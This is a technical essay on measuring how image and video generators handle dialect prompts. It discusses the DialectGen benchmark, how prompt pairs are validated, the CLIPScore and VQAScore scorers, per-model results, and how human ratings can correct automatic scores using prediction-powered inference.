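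Researchers could test with little effort whether filtering the pairs with a language model would make the benchmark too easy. They could ask a model to judge all 3,276 of the original DialectGen pairs, including the rejected ones, and compare its answers with those of several dialect speakers. The filter would make the benchmark too easy if the generators' scores drop more on pairs that the people approved and the model rejected.

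### A recommended protocol

The following procedure uses the parts of the DialectGen method that work and repairs the ones that don't.

1. Test judges on vocabulary as well as grammar. A short quiz could mix real dialect words with invented ones, to catch people who claim to know everything. Judges should come from different regions and age groups if the dialect's words vary between them.
2. Show three dialect speakers the dialect prompt alone and ask what it describes. Then show them the SAE prompt and ask separately whether the two mean the same and whether a speaker of the dialect would use the sentence.
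3. Show the dialect prompt alone to three SAE speakers who don't speak the dialect, and ask what picture they would expect. After they answer, give them a list of other possible readings and ask which are reasonable. A language model can draft this list, since people will decide what counts. The SAE speakers should check the standard prompt for second readings too.
4. Mix in pairs that are wrong on purpose, at a rate of perhaps one in twenty, and record how many the judges approve.
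5. Keep a pair in the main set if at least two of the three dialect speakers describe the intended scene before they see the SAE prompt, at least two say that the prompts mean the same, and the SAE speakers have found no reasonable second reading. Put ambiguous pairs in a separate set. Repair the other failures where possible and have new judges check them.
6. If a language model screens the pairs, send those it rejects to people instead of deleting them, and have people check a random sample of those it approves.
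7. Publish every individual answer, the agreement between judges and the share of planted mistakes that they approved. Report the drop in score for all the kept pairs and again for the pairs on which every judge agreed. If the two figures are close, a few remaining bad pairs are unlikely to matter.

The two-of-three rule in the fifth step keeps more bad pairs than requiring all three to agree would, but it discards far fewer good ones. The separate figure for unanimous pairs shows whether the looser rule changed the result. The numbers are rules of thumb, and a study that expects a small drop, as for British English, needs a stricter rule than one that expects a drop of 40%.

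The extra work is affordable. Six judgments of 30 seconds for each of the 3,276 original pairs would take about 164 hours and cost around $2,500 at the rate Zhou and colleagues paid. By their figures, generating the videos for one of the five video models, Nvidia's Cosmos-1, took about 1,815 hours on a graphics processor.

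## Automatic scoring against one shared meaning

Once people have approved a prompt pair, the outputs generated from it have to be scored. The fourth premise requires the scoring to be fair to both outputs and to measure them against the same meaning. *DialectGen* covers 17 models and thousands of prompts, so programs did most of the scoring and people rated a 5% sample.

### How the two scorers work

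Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned the image-text model CLIP into a scorer. CLIP learned from 400 million pictures and captions collected from the web. One part of it converts a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another part does the same for a text. Training adjusted both parts so that a picture and its own caption have embeddings that point in similar directions. CLIPScore measures how close the two directions are:

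CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(text embedding, image embedding), 0).

The factor of 2.5 only makes the scores easier to read. Hessel and colleagues saw cosines between roughly 0 and 0.4, and multiplying by 2.5 spreads them between roughly 0 and 1. The CLIPScores in DialectGen lie between about 18 and 32, so they appear to be cosines multiplied by 100, without the factor of 2.5. The difference in scale doesn't affect a relative drop, because any constant factor cancels.

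In one test, Hessel and colleagues checked whether CLIPScore could detect an error similar to a generator misreading a dialect word. They used captions in which someone had replaced one thing with a plausible wrong one, such as "motorcycle" with "bicycle". CLIPScore gave the true caption the higher score in 87.2% of cases.

Because CLIP responds so little to word order, it can confuse a horse eating grass with grass eating a horse. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, proposed VQAScore to fix this. It uses a model that answers questions about pictures. To score a picture against "a man selling eggplant", a program asks the model whether the figure shows "a man selling eggplant" and requests a yes or no. The score is the probability that the model gives to "Yes":

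VQAScore(image, text) = P("Yes" | image, question containing the text).

For a video, the program averages the scores of several frames. On Winoground, a test in which each item has two pictures and two easily confused captions, VQAScore got every match right in 46.0% of items. CLIPScore did so in 7.8%, below the 16.7% expected from guessing, and people did so in 85.5%.

DialectGen's prompts are short and rarely depend on word order, so CLIPScore's weakness with grammar matters less. Either scorer should be able to tell, for example, whether the output shows a squid on the counter.

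### Scoring both outputs against the standard prompt

Scoring each picture against the prompt that produced it can exaggerate the drop if the scorer handles the dialect word poorly. It can also hide a real failure if the generator and the scorer make the same mistake. For example, Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses a text encoder taken from CLIP. If CLIP encodes "whip" as a leather whip, the generator will draw a leather whip, and the picture will still get a high CLIPScore for "a parked whip", so no drop appears.

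Zhou and colleagues avoided both problems by scoring both pictures against the SAE prompt, which serves as the reference prompt. If A is the scorer and the generator makes n pictures from each prompt, the scores for a pair are

standard score = average over the n standard pictures of A(reference prompt, picture)

dialect score = average over the n dialect pictures of A(reference prompt, picture)

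relative drop = (standard score − dialect score) / standard score.

The scorer never receives the word "brinjal", so the score doesn't depend on whether the scorer can interpret that word. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) uses the same design for a different problem. It changes a few characters of a caption, generates a picture from the altered caption, and measures the CLIPScore between that picture and the original caption.

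The method depends on human judges catching every mismatch in meaning between paired prompts, because the scorer can't detect them. *DialectGen* pairs "broken glass" with "broken mirror", so a generator that reasonably draws a broken window for "broken glass" will lose points.

The reference prompt should also describe something visible. Some of the standard prompts ask for "a leased car", "a rental car" or "a second-hand car", and a lease doesn't show in a picture. Hessel and colleagues found a similar limit with news captions, which often contain facts that can't be checked from the photograph. When choosing between two such captions, CLIPScore agreed with people 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A scorer can still detect whether "a leased whip" produced a car, but not whether the car is leased, so including the lease adds noise to both scores.

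To check whether the reference prompt was needed, a researcher can also score the standard pictures against the dialect prompt. If good pictures of eggplants score 80 against "eggplant" but 45 against "brinjal", the scorer handles the dialect word badly, and scoring each picture against its own prompt would have been unfair.

### What the percentage means

The size of a relative drop depends heavily on the scorer. These are the scores of the same Stable Diffusion 1.5 pictures for the concise Indian English pairs:

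| Scorer | Standard pictures | Dialect pictures | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | 81.29 | 47.03 | 42% |
| CLIPScore | 29.44 | 24.38 | 17% |

The drop on CLIPScore looks mild because a wrong picture still scores fairly high. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (Lee, 2025) measured how far the cosine fell when a program replaced an object's name in a correct caption with another object's name. For one version of CLIP, the average fall was 0.037, or 3.7 points on the table's scale. Those captions described whole scenes, so much of the text still fitted the picture. Even so, a loss of five points out of 29 may mean that a large share of the pictures show the wrong thing.

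One remedy is to measure the score of an unrelated picture and subtract it:

adjusted drop = (standard score − dialect score) / (standard score − score of an unrelated picture).

If pictures unrelated to the prompt had a CLIPScore of about 17.4, the adjusted drop in the table would be 42%, the same as for VQAScore. Zhou and colleagues don't report a score for unrelated pictures, but it would be easy to get by scoring each picture against the reference prompt of another pair.

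VQAScore probably needs the same correction, because question-answering models can be biased toward "Yes". In one test by Lin and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5, an open model of this kind, answered "Yes" to 80% of the questions whose correct answer was "No".

This also affects how we should read the 42% relative drop. Suppose that each dialect picture is either as good as the standard ones, scoring 81.29, or plainly wrong. If the wrong pictures score 0, they make up 42% of the total. If they score 20, they make up 56%. So the relative drop isn't the failure rate and may well understate it.

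Hessel and colleagues note that their factor of 2.5 suits one version of CLIP, and that larger versions could produce a different range of cosines. A "15% drop in CLIPScore" may therefore mean different things in studies that use different versions.

Changing the scorer can change which model looks worst. On concise prompts, DALL-E 2, an OpenAI model from 2022, had the largest drop of any image model by both VQAScore (32.79%) and human ratings. By CLIPScore, its drop was 9.97%, smaller than for any version of Stable Diffusion.

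### A formula that doesn't match the table

*DialectGen*'s equation for the relative drop can't be right as printed. The left side is the formula given above, which divides one average by another. The right side computes a relative drop for each picture separately and adds these up, which usually gives a different value.

Suppose two pictures from the standard prompt score 80 and 40, and two from the dialect prompt score 60 and 20. The averages are 60 and 40, so the relative drop is 33%. Pairing the pictures in order gives drops of 25% and 50%, which add up to 75%. If the two dialect pictures are listed in the opposite order, the drops become 75% and −50%, which add up to 25%. The order is arbitrary because each picture comes from a random seed. Dividing the sums by two gives 37.5% or 12.5%, neither of which matches the 33% drop in the averages.

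The published results don't seem to have this problem. Stable Diffusion 1.5 averaged 77.41 on the concise standard prompts for African American English and 62.31 on the dialect prompts. The drop between those averages is 19.51%, which matches the results table, and the same calculation reproduces the model's drops for the other four dialects. The paper describes averaging the drops for individual pairs, but the table evidently compares average scores for a whole dialect. A model's overall drop is the plain average of its five dialect drops, so each dialect counts equally however many pairs it has.

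Comparing averages is better than computing a relative drop for each pair, which can take absurd values when the standard score is low. If the generator fails on both prompts and scores 5 on the standard one and 15 on the other, the "drop" is −200%, and one such pair can outweigh several good ones. For the same reason, a table of results by word should show points lost, not a percentage.

### The results by model and dialect

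The table shows relative drops in VQAScore, in percent, for some of the models. The dialect columns are for concise prompts. Cosmos-1, Open-Sora and Wan 2.1 generate video, and the others generate images.

| Model | African American | British | Chicano | Indian | Singaporean | Average, concise | Average, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 19.51 | 8.66 | 36.50 | 42.15 | 28.48 | 27.06 | 16.17 |
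| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 28.30 | 9.74 | 42.66 | 41.90 | 24.56 | 29.43 | 19.54 |
| FLUX.1 | 30.61 | 10.83 | 44.64 | 42.59 | 32.62 | 32.26 | 21.25 |
| DALL-E 2 | 35.87 | 7.95 | 48.78 | 47.21 | 24.14 | 32.79 | 20.20 |
| DALL-E 3 | 18.97 | 3.58 | 41.95 | 31.90 | 25.56 | 24.39 | 13.27 |
| gpt-image-1 | 26.12 | 5.20 | 26.09 | 26.51 | 11.99 | 19.18 | 10.97 |
| Cosmos-1 | 22.15 | 9.69 | 26.10 | 27.44 | 17.09 | 20.49 | 14.28 |
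| Open-Sora | 22.59 | 9.19 | 43.09 | 31.74 | 26.53 | 26.63 | 14.10 |
| Wan 2.1 | 52.68 | 31.27 | 43.83 | 53.38 | 55.47 | 47.33 | 31.94 |

British words lowered every image model's score by less than 11%, while Chicano and Indian words lowered most models' scores by about 40%. Faulty pairs may explain some of this difference between dialects, but probably not all of it.

Newer models weren't reliably more robust. Between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, released two years apart, the average score on concise standard prompts rose from 79.3 to 86.2, while the average on dialect prompts rose only from 57.7 to 60.9. The relative drop from standard to dialect prompts therefore grew from 27.06% to 29.43%.

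The abstract of *DialectGen* reports drops of 32.26% to 48.17%. Both figures are for concise prompts, but they come from different measures. The lower is FLUX.1's drop in VQAScore, and the higher is the drop in human ratings for Wan 2.1, a video model from Alibaba. On concise prompts, 14 of the 18 results show a smaller drop in VQAScore than FLUX.1's, so the lower figure is not the minimum. (There are 18 results from 17 models because the group tested DALL-E 3 twice.) Measured by VQAScore alone, the drops ranged from 18.25% to 47.33% on concise prompts and from 10.77% to 31.94% on detailed ones.

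The largest drops are somewhat suspect for another reason. Video generators usually start from noise and remove it in a series of steps, and to save computing time the group ran Wan 2.1 with only 12 steps and 10 frames. CogVideoX ran with 10 steps and 10 frames, while the other three video models ran with 30 to 50 steps. Wan 2.1 and CogVideoX also had the lowest scores on standard prompts. Their scores fell by 31% and 24% on British words, while no other model lost more than 11%.

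Zhou and colleagues argue that a few frames are enough to judge whether a video fits its prompt. That seems right, but too few steps could spoil every frame. They suggest instead that Wan 2.1's result arose because its encoder was trained on text with few dialect words. Both explanations could be true. Running the two models again with 50 steps would show how much the settings matter.

### Generators released since

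No published dialect-word test seems to cover any image generator newer than gpt-image-1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Image generators have improved a great deal since then. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional raters gave GPT Image 1 an average of 5.48 out of 10 for how well its pictures matched the prompts, and GPT Image 2 an average of 8.96. But the Stable Diffusion results suggest that a model that makes better pictures for standard prompts does not necessarily have a smaller drop on dialect prompts.

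The closest recent test concerns figurative language. *Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) gave 193 figurative sentences to five generators, including GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana Pro. A language model, GPT-5.5, then answered four multiple-choice questions about each picture. One was whether the picture showed something that the sentence mentioned only as a comparison. That error resembles drawing a leather whip for "a man driving his whip". The results can't replace a dialect test, but the separate questions are worth copying, because VQAScore's single probability can't distinguish a picture of the wrong object from a blurry picture of the right one. For "whip", one question could be whether the picture shows a car, and another whether it shows a leather whip.

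Prompt rewriting complicates tests of newer systems. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026) reports that proprietary generators rewrite a prompt before drawing it, and that GPT-Image and Nano Banana don't reveal the rewritten text. Rewriting can also translate the prompt. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026), DALL-E 3 and Google's Imagen returned every revised prompt in English, whatever the original language. If the rewriting turns "brinjal" into "eggplant", the image model never receives the dialect word. The test then measures the whole system, which is useful to someone who wants a picture but not to a researcher who wants to know whether the image model can interpret "brinjal".

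Zhou and colleagues tested DALL-E 3 with and without rewriting, which gives some idea of the effect. Rewriting reduced the average drop on concise prompts from 24.39% to 18.25%. The drop shrank most for Chicano English (41.95% to 26.86%) and Singaporean English, where it halved. But it grew for African American English (18.97% to 22.11%) and British English (3.58% to 6.48%).

For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the same kind of rewriting barely raised the average dialect score, from 57.8 to 58.5. Asking GPT-5 to translate the prompts into SAE raised it to 64.6, still far below the 77.9 for standard prompts. Rewriting seems to solve only part of the problem at best, though the language models that newer systems use for it may do better.

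Better generators may also need better scorers. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) reports that scores on two older automatic benchmarks, GenEval and DPG-Bench, are now clustered so close to the top that small differences are hard to interpret, and that the benchmarks' rankings can differ from people's preferences. VQAScore may be developing the same problem, since gpt-image-1 already averaged 90 on the concise standard prompts, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher. If the scorer can't detect improvements on the standard prompts, the relative drop will shrink even when the true gap between the two wordings stays the same.

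### Other ways to compare two scores

A model can have a small relative drop because it is mediocre on both prompts. *DialectGen* calls Nvidia's Cosmos-1 the most robust of the five video models. These are averages over the five dialects for concise prompts, in VQAScore:

| Model | Standard | Dialect | Points lost | Relative drop | Lowest dialect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-1 | 73.7 | 58.5 | 15.2 | 20.5% | 53.3 (Chicano) |
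| Open-Sora | 84.2 | 61.7 | 22.5 | 26.6% | 48.5 (Chicano) |
| VideoCrafter-2 | 85.0 | 59.1 | 25.9 | 30.2% | 42.9 (Chicano) |
| CogVideoX | 56.9 | 32.3 | 24.5 | 42.6% | 26.0 (Singaporean) |
| Wan 2.1 | 63.7 | 33.6 | 30.2 | 47.3% | 29.6 (African American) |

Cosmos-1 has the smallest drop, but Open-Sora's videos fit dialect prompts better on average and for four of the five dialects, all but Chicano English. The dialect scores are therefore more useful for choosing a generator, while the drop shows whether a generator treats two wordings of the same request equally.

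Models can also rank differently by points lost than by relative drop. CogVideoX lost fewer points than VideoCrafter-2 but a much larger share of its score, because its standard score was so low. Neither measure is the correct one, and readers can calculate either if a report gives both average scores.

The worst dialect's result is worth reporting because the average may not match the result for any single dialect. DALL-E 3's average drop is 24.39%, but its drop is 3.58% for British English and 41.95% for Chicano English. However, the worst of several noisy figures tends to look worse than it really is, so a small set of pairs will exaggerate the worst dialect's drop.

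Another option is to compare the order of the models on the two kinds of prompt. For the 13 results from image models, the rank correlation between the average standard and dialect scores on concise prompts is 0.93, so the models would rank in nearly the same order with either wording. FLUX.1, though, scored slightly higher than Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the standard prompts (80.5 against 79.3) and lower on the dialect prompts (54.5 against 57.7). A high rank correlation also doesn't show how much worse the results are for dialect speakers, since the order would stay the same if every model lost half its score.

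The easiest result to understand is a count of flips, which are items that pass in one wording and fail in the other. For pictures, the researcher has to decide what counts as passing, perhaps showing the named object. Suppose that 85 of 100 standard pictures pass and 60 of the dialect ones do. That could mean that 25 pairs flipped from passing to failing, or that 35 did and 10 flipped the other way. A dialect word is unlikely to improve a picture, so the 10 flips from failing to passing suggest how many of the 35 might be due to chance or faulty pairs. Flip counts depend less on the scorer's scale than a relative drop does, but they depend on where the researcher sets the pass mark, and they leave out pictures that got worse without failing.

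*MetaLogic* (2025) uses no reference prompt. It directly compares the two pictures generated from a pair of logically equivalent sentences and counts how often they don't match. Depending on the kind of logical rewriting, 52% to 86% of the pairs it tested on generators such as FLUX.1 and DALL-E 3 were mismatched. This method needs no scorer that relates text to pictures, but it can't show which of the two pictures is wrong. It would also give a perfect score to a generator that draws the same purple pastries for "eggplant" and "brinjal".

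### When the scorer reacts to wording

Automatic scorers can have dialect problems too, as researchers first found with text. *Dialect-robust Evaluation of Generated Text* (Sun, Sellam and colleagues, 2023) tested scorers that compare a program's text with a reference text. They often gave a higher score to an output with the wrong meaning in the reference's dialect than to one with the right meaning in another dialect. The paper's remedy, NANO, adds information about region and language to the scorer's training. This made the scores less sensitive to dialect, and they agreed with human ratings as well as before.

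Scoring against the reference prompt avoids this bias in picture tests, because a picture of an eggplant isn't in any dialect. When the output is text, though, a model may reply to an Indian English request in Indian English, and comparing that reply with an SAE reference can penalize its dialect, which is the bias that Sun and colleagues found. Questions with a single checkable answer, like the multiple-choice tests that Kostić and colleagues used, avoid the problem.

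Even for pictures, the wording of the reference prompt can affect the score. Lee tested nine image-text models on 40,000 photographs with human captions. In one part of the experiment, Lee reworded the captions without changing their meaning. In another, Lee changed an object, a color or a number to make the caption false. A good scorer should give a reworded caption almost the same score as the original and a false one a lower score.

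| Model | Average change in cosine after rewording | True caption scored above the false one |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.009 | 87.3% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.010 | 90.8% |
| SigLIP base (224) | 0.055 | 47.4% |
| SigLIP2 base (224) | 0.041 | 64.9% |

The two SigLIP models come from a newer family than CLIP. The older one picked the true caption slightly less often than random guessing would, although such models do well on standard image-recognition tests. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP because it is newer could therefore give a researcher a worse scorer for this purpose.

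CLIP's change of 0.009 is 0.9 points on DialectGen's scale. That is small compared with the drop of 5.06 points for Indian English with Stable Diffusion 1.5, but larger than gpt-image-1's drop of 0.68 points on concise British prompts. Much of the change should cancel in a paired test, because both pictures are scored against the same reference prompt. It may not cancel completely when the reference prompt is odd, as with "a gasoline station" or "a soccer with black spots".

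VQAScore also depends on the wording of its question. Lin and colleagues tried 16 wordings with three question-answering models. Most worked about equally well, but clear questions that asked for a yes or no answer did better than the bare prompt followed by a question mark. LLaVA-1.5 was less stable than the other two models.

A simple check for either scorer is to write two or three natural versions of each reference prompt, such as "a man selling eggplants" and "a man who sells eggplant", and score every picture against all of them. A 40% drop will easily persist across these versions. If a 3% drop disappears or changes sign, it reflects the choice of reference wording as much as the dialect word.

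## Combining human ratings with automatic scores

An automatic scorer can score every output in a benchmark, but nobody knows in advance how large its errors are. People are better at telling whether a picture shows an eggplant, but having them rate every output would take too long and cost too much. A study can better defend the fourth premise by having people rate a sample of the outputs and using those ratings to correct the automatic scores.

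### How people rated the DialectGen outputs

Zhou and colleagues had people rate 5% of the outputs. Three raters independently scored each one from 0 to 10 for how well it matched the scene in the reference prompt. Zhou and colleagues then divided the ratings by ten to match the scale of the automatic scorers and calculated the relative drop with the same formula.

A rater sees "a man selling eggplant" next to the picture even if the generator received "brinjal", so any reader of English can do the job. This makes output rating much easier to staff than pair validation. But raters, like automatic scorers, can't notice a bad pair such as "broken glass" and "broken mirror".

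Raters shouldn't know which prompt or model produced a picture, what its automatic score was, or that the study is about dialects. A rater who knows a picture came from a dialect prompt may expect a failure and mark it down, or may make allowances for the unusual word. Either habit would change the measured drop. The two pictures from a pair should also appear separately, in random order among many others, because raters will probably judge a poor picture more harshly when they see it beside a good one. Zhou and colleagues don't report whether they took these precautions.

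FLUX.1 drew smarter settings for "eggplant" than for "brinjal", so a rater who likes smart settings could favor the "eggplant" pictures even with the prompt hidden. It would help to ask raters a narrower question, such as whether the man is selling eggplants, and then have them mark the eggplants in the picture. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) did something similar with text in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*. When they had people highlight the passage that supported their verdict on an answer, the judgments improved substantially at no extra cost. They also found that ratings varied more between people on a five-point scale than on a three-point one, so an eleven-point scale may be quite noisy.

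Three raters per output may not be the best use of the money either. Suppose that the true difference between the two outputs varies from pair to pair with variance F, and that each rater adds noise with variance A. If k people rate each of n pairs,

variance of the average difference = (F + A/k) / n.

In the text tasks that Chaganty and colleagues studied, rater noise ranged from about a third to slightly more than 100% of the real variation. If both equal F, having three people rate the same 100 pairs gives a variance of 0.0133 F. Collecting one rating for each of 300 pairs takes the same amount of work and halves the variance to 0.0067 F. A study still needs several people to rate some of the same pairs, or it can't report how well they agree.

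### What the correlations show

Zhou and colleagues compared the drops in human ratings with the drops in each automatic scorer's scores. They report a Pearson correlation of 0.968 for VQAScore and 0.924 for CLIPScore, where 1 would mean that the two sets of drops, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line. They consider these figures strong evidence that their automatic scores are valid.

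The meaning of the correlations depends on the data used to compute them. The results table has 36 rows, one for each of the 18 model results at each of the two prompt lengths, and each row gives the average drop by all three measures. Correlating the columns of this table gives 0.969 and 0.922, so the group almost certainly used these 36 averages rather than thousands of individual pictures.

These are the relative drops, in percent, for some of the rows:

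| Model | Prompts | People | VQAScore | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | Concise | 36.43 | 32.26 | 10.88 |
| DALL-E 2 | Concise | 38.63 | 32.79 | 9.97 |
| DALL-E 3 with prompt rewriting | Detailed | 6.55 | 10.77 | 2.97 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Detailed | 14.33 | 15.93 | 5.16 |
| Cosmos-1 | Detailed | 18.04 | 14.28 | 4.30 |
| VideoCrafter-2 | Detailed | 22.59 | 18.31 | 5.91 |
| Average of all 36 rows | Both | 25.2 | 23.8 | 7.9 |

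Two measures can correlate almost perfectly and still differ on the size of every drop. Adding ten points to each automatic drop, or dividing each one by three, would not change the correlation. CLIPScore comes close to the second case, since its average drop is less than a third of the average drop in human ratings, yet its correlation with those ratings is 0.92.

VQAScore's error is smaller, but it varies with the model and the type of prompt. On concise prompts, human ratings gave a larger drop than VQAScore in 17 of the 18 results, with an average of 31.7% against 29.1%. On detailed prompts, the two averages are almost equal (18.7% and 18.5%) because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Compared with human ratings, VQAScore gives a drop that is nearly two thirds larger for DALL-E 3 with prompt rewriting and more than four percentage points smaller for VideoCrafter-2. Cosmos-1 looks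 slightly more robust than Stable Diffusion 1.4 by VQAScore but clearly less robust by human ratings.

Some of these gaps may be due to chance. VQAScore covered all the outputs and people rated only 5% of them, so the two columns describe different sets of pairs. Five percent of the 2,100 pairs would be about 52 pairs per model at each prompt length. If the differences between paired outputs have a standard deviation (their typical distance from the average) of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average of 52 of them could be off by 0.08. For a model with a standard score of 0.8, that is ten percentage points of relative drop, more than any gap in the table between people and VQAScore. The pattern in 17 of 18 results is less likely to be due to chance, but if the raters saw the same prompts for every model, an unrepresentative sample of prompts could have pushed all the results in the same direction.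 Comparing people and VQAScore on the same 5% of outputs would remove this problem.

Combining the two prompt lengths also inflates CLIPScore's correlation with human ratings. All three measures showed much larger drops on concise prompts, and that shared difference alone produces a strong correlation. Within the concise prompts, CLIPScore's correlation is 0.79, while VQAScore's is still 0.97.

Even a correlation of 0.97 between averages leaves open how well the scorer agrees with people on single pictures. Suppose that human ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3 from picture to picture, and that each automatic score equals the human rating plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.4. The correlation for single pictures is then

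0.3 / √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.6.

Averaging over 400 pictures shrinks the error to 0.4/20 = 0.02. If the averages for different models have a standard deviation of 0.08, the correlation between human and automatic averages is

0.08 / √(0.08² + 0.02²) = 0.97.

Chaganty and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They had people judge whether programs had answered questions correctly, and compared the judgments with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. The two agreed well on which programs were better. For the individual answers of one program, the correlation was only 0.31. ROUGE-L gave low scores to most wrong answers, but also to many right answers that used different words. People judged 1,100 of the 1,455 distinct answers correct, and ROUGE-L scored 815 of the correct ones below 0.5.

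Agreement between automatic scores and human ratings on single pictures matters when a study reports results for each word, because about a dozen pairs per word are too few for errors to reliably average out. This agreement also largely determines how many human ratings a study can save by combining the two.

Scoring errors that differ between the two sides of a pair can also distort a paired test. If a scorer gives every picture 0.1 too much, the difference between the standard and dialect pictures is still right. If it does this only for the dialect pictures, it hides part of the drop. Liu and colleagues found signs of such an error in a language model used as a judge. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, they compared its scores for 96 replies with human ratings on a scale from 0 to 5. Its average error was zero, but it scored replies to the original prompts 0.37 points higher than people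 did, and replies to versions with typing errors 0.32 points lower.

Errors like these would make typing errors seem about 0.7 points more harmful than they were. In the main experiment, the judge's scores for the four models fell by only 0.22 to 0.52 points at the highest rate of typing errors. The 0.7 is a rough estimate, because the check covered just 24 replies of each kind and they weren't matched, but it is large enough to make the MT-Bench result for typing errors doubtful.

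### Correcting the automatic scores

A small set of human ratings can remove the average error from a large set of automatic scores. Suppose that a program has scored both outputs of N pairs, and that people have rated both outputs of n of those pairs. For each pair, let S be the automatic score of the standard output minus that of the dialect output, and let H be the same difference in human ratings. Then

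estimate = (average of S over all N pairs) + (average of H − S over the n rated pairs).

The first term is precise because it uses every pair, but it includes the scorer's bias. The second term measures that bias on the pairs that have both human and automatic scores. If the scorer understates the difference by 0.03 on average, the second term will be about 0.03 and the sum will be right on average. This works however bad the scorer is, though a bad scorer makes the result less precise.

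Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave this approach the name by which most researchers in machine learning now know it. They developed it for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many predictions from a model, and demonstrated it on data about proteins, galaxies and forests, among others. When the rated pairs are separate from the N automatically scored ones, their formula for the uncertainty is

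variance = Var(H − S)/n + Var(S)/N,

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

The idea is older than the name. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, points out that survey statisticians published the same formula in 1976. Chaganty and colleagues reached a close relative of it through control variates, a standard technique for reducing noise in computer simulations. A control variate is a quantity that varies together with the one of interest and whose average is already well known. The connection is easier to see if we rearrange the estimate:

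estimate = (average of H over the rated pairs) + λ × (average of S over all pairs − average of S over the rated pairs).

With λ = 1, this is the same estimate as before. If the rated pairs happen to include many hard dialect words, their average automatic difference will be larger than the average for all pairs, so the second term will be negative and pull the estimate down. With λ = 0, the estimate ignores the scorer. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), prediction-powered inference and control variates are equivalent for averages.

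### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has 2,000 pairs and people have rated 100 of them. The average automatic difference is 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the rated pairs, the human difference is on average 0.03 larger than the automatic one. The standard deviations are 0.3 for the automatic differences, 0.3 for the human differences, and 0.2 for the gap between them.

The estimate is 0.24 + 0.03 = 0.27. Its 95% margin is

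1.96 × √(0.2²/100 + 0.3²/2000) = 1.96 × √(0.0004 + 0.000045) = 0.041.

The ratings alone would give a margin of 1.96 × 0.3/√100 = 0.059. It would take about 200 rated pairs to get the margin down to 0.041 without the automatic scores, so the scorer saves about half of the rating work. (Here the 100 rated pairs are part of the 2,000, so the two terms of the variance aren't quite independent. With the correction that Mozer gives for this, the margin is 0.040.)

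The automatic scores alone would have a smaller margin, 0.013, but it would cover only chance in which pairs were included in the benchmark, not the scorer's bias. The resulting range, 0.227 to 0.253, would exclude the better estimate of 0.27.

Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the small number of ratings. Increasing the benchmark to 20,000 pairs would reduce the margin only from 0.041 to 0.039, while rating 400 pairs instead of 100 would reduce it to 0.024.

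The gap of 0.03 has its own margin of 0.039, so the true gap could be zero. Adding the correction only when the gap is clearly different from zero would leave small biases in place. The stated margin would also be too narrow, because it is calculated as if the correction were always added.

In this example, the correlation between the human and automatic differences is 0.78. If it were 0.31, as it is for individual answers scored by ROUGE-L, the standard deviation of the gap would be about 0.35 and the margin would rise to 0.070, wider than with the ratings alone. Choosing λ to suit the scorer avoids this by giving a weak scorer less weight. The best λ reduces the margin to 0.056 for the weak scorer and 0.038 for the good one.

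### What the method saves in practice

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, worked out the method for comparing two systems on the same inputs, and the same calculation applies to comparing two wordings. They showed that when unrated pairs far outnumber rated ones, the share of human ratings saved is about the square of the correlation between H and S. A correlation of 0.78 saves about 60% of the ratings, and one of 0.31 saves about 10%.

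Chaganty and colleagues collected 10,000 human judgments of text summaries and answers to questions, and their method reduced the cost by only 7% to 13%. They also proved that no other unbiased method using the same scorer could be more precise in the worst case. Noisy raters and the scorers of the time, which mostly counted overlapping words, limited the savings. The researchers estimated that with a scorer that matched the average human judgment perfectly, a study would need between a seventh and somewhat under half as many ratings.

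Gao and colleagues tested the method of combining human ratings with automatic scores on six sets of machine translations that people had already rated in full. They repeatedly drew 20 to 200 translations with their human ratings and 800 without, then compared the estimates with the average human rating for the full set. With GEMBA, a scorer based on a language model, the 95% ranges calculated from automatic scores alone contained this average only about 30% of the time. Ranges corrected with the human ratings contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human ratings alone.

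The method is becoming more common in evaluating language models. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) cites eight papers since 2024 that combine human feedback with automatic judges in this way. However, Gao and colleagues tested only translation, and warn that the standard formula can understate uncertainty when the rated sample is small.

Zhou and colleagues could apply the correction to DialectGen without collecting new data, provided that people rated both outputs of a pair. They would then have about 105 rated pairs and 2,100 automatically scored pairs per model, which is nearly the situation in the worked example. The same ratings would also give the correlation between H and S for single pairs. The published 0.968 can't be used for this because it was calculated from averages.

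### Which outputs people should rate

Correcting a difference requires knowing the scorer's error on both sides of it. Suppose that the average scores behind the worked example are these:

| | Standard pictures | Dialect pictures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic score | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Human rating | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.27 |

The scorer is 0.02 too low on the standard pictures and 0.01 too high on the dialect ones, so the true difference is 0.82 − 0.55 = 0.27. If people rated only the dialect pictures, the corrected difference would be 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25. If they rated only the standard ones, it would be 0.82 − 0.56 = 0.26. Pooling all the ratings into one correction is worse, because it adds the average error of 0.005 to both scores and leaves the difference at 0.24. Mozer shows that more ratings can't reduce this bias, since the pooled correction always cancels in the subtraction.

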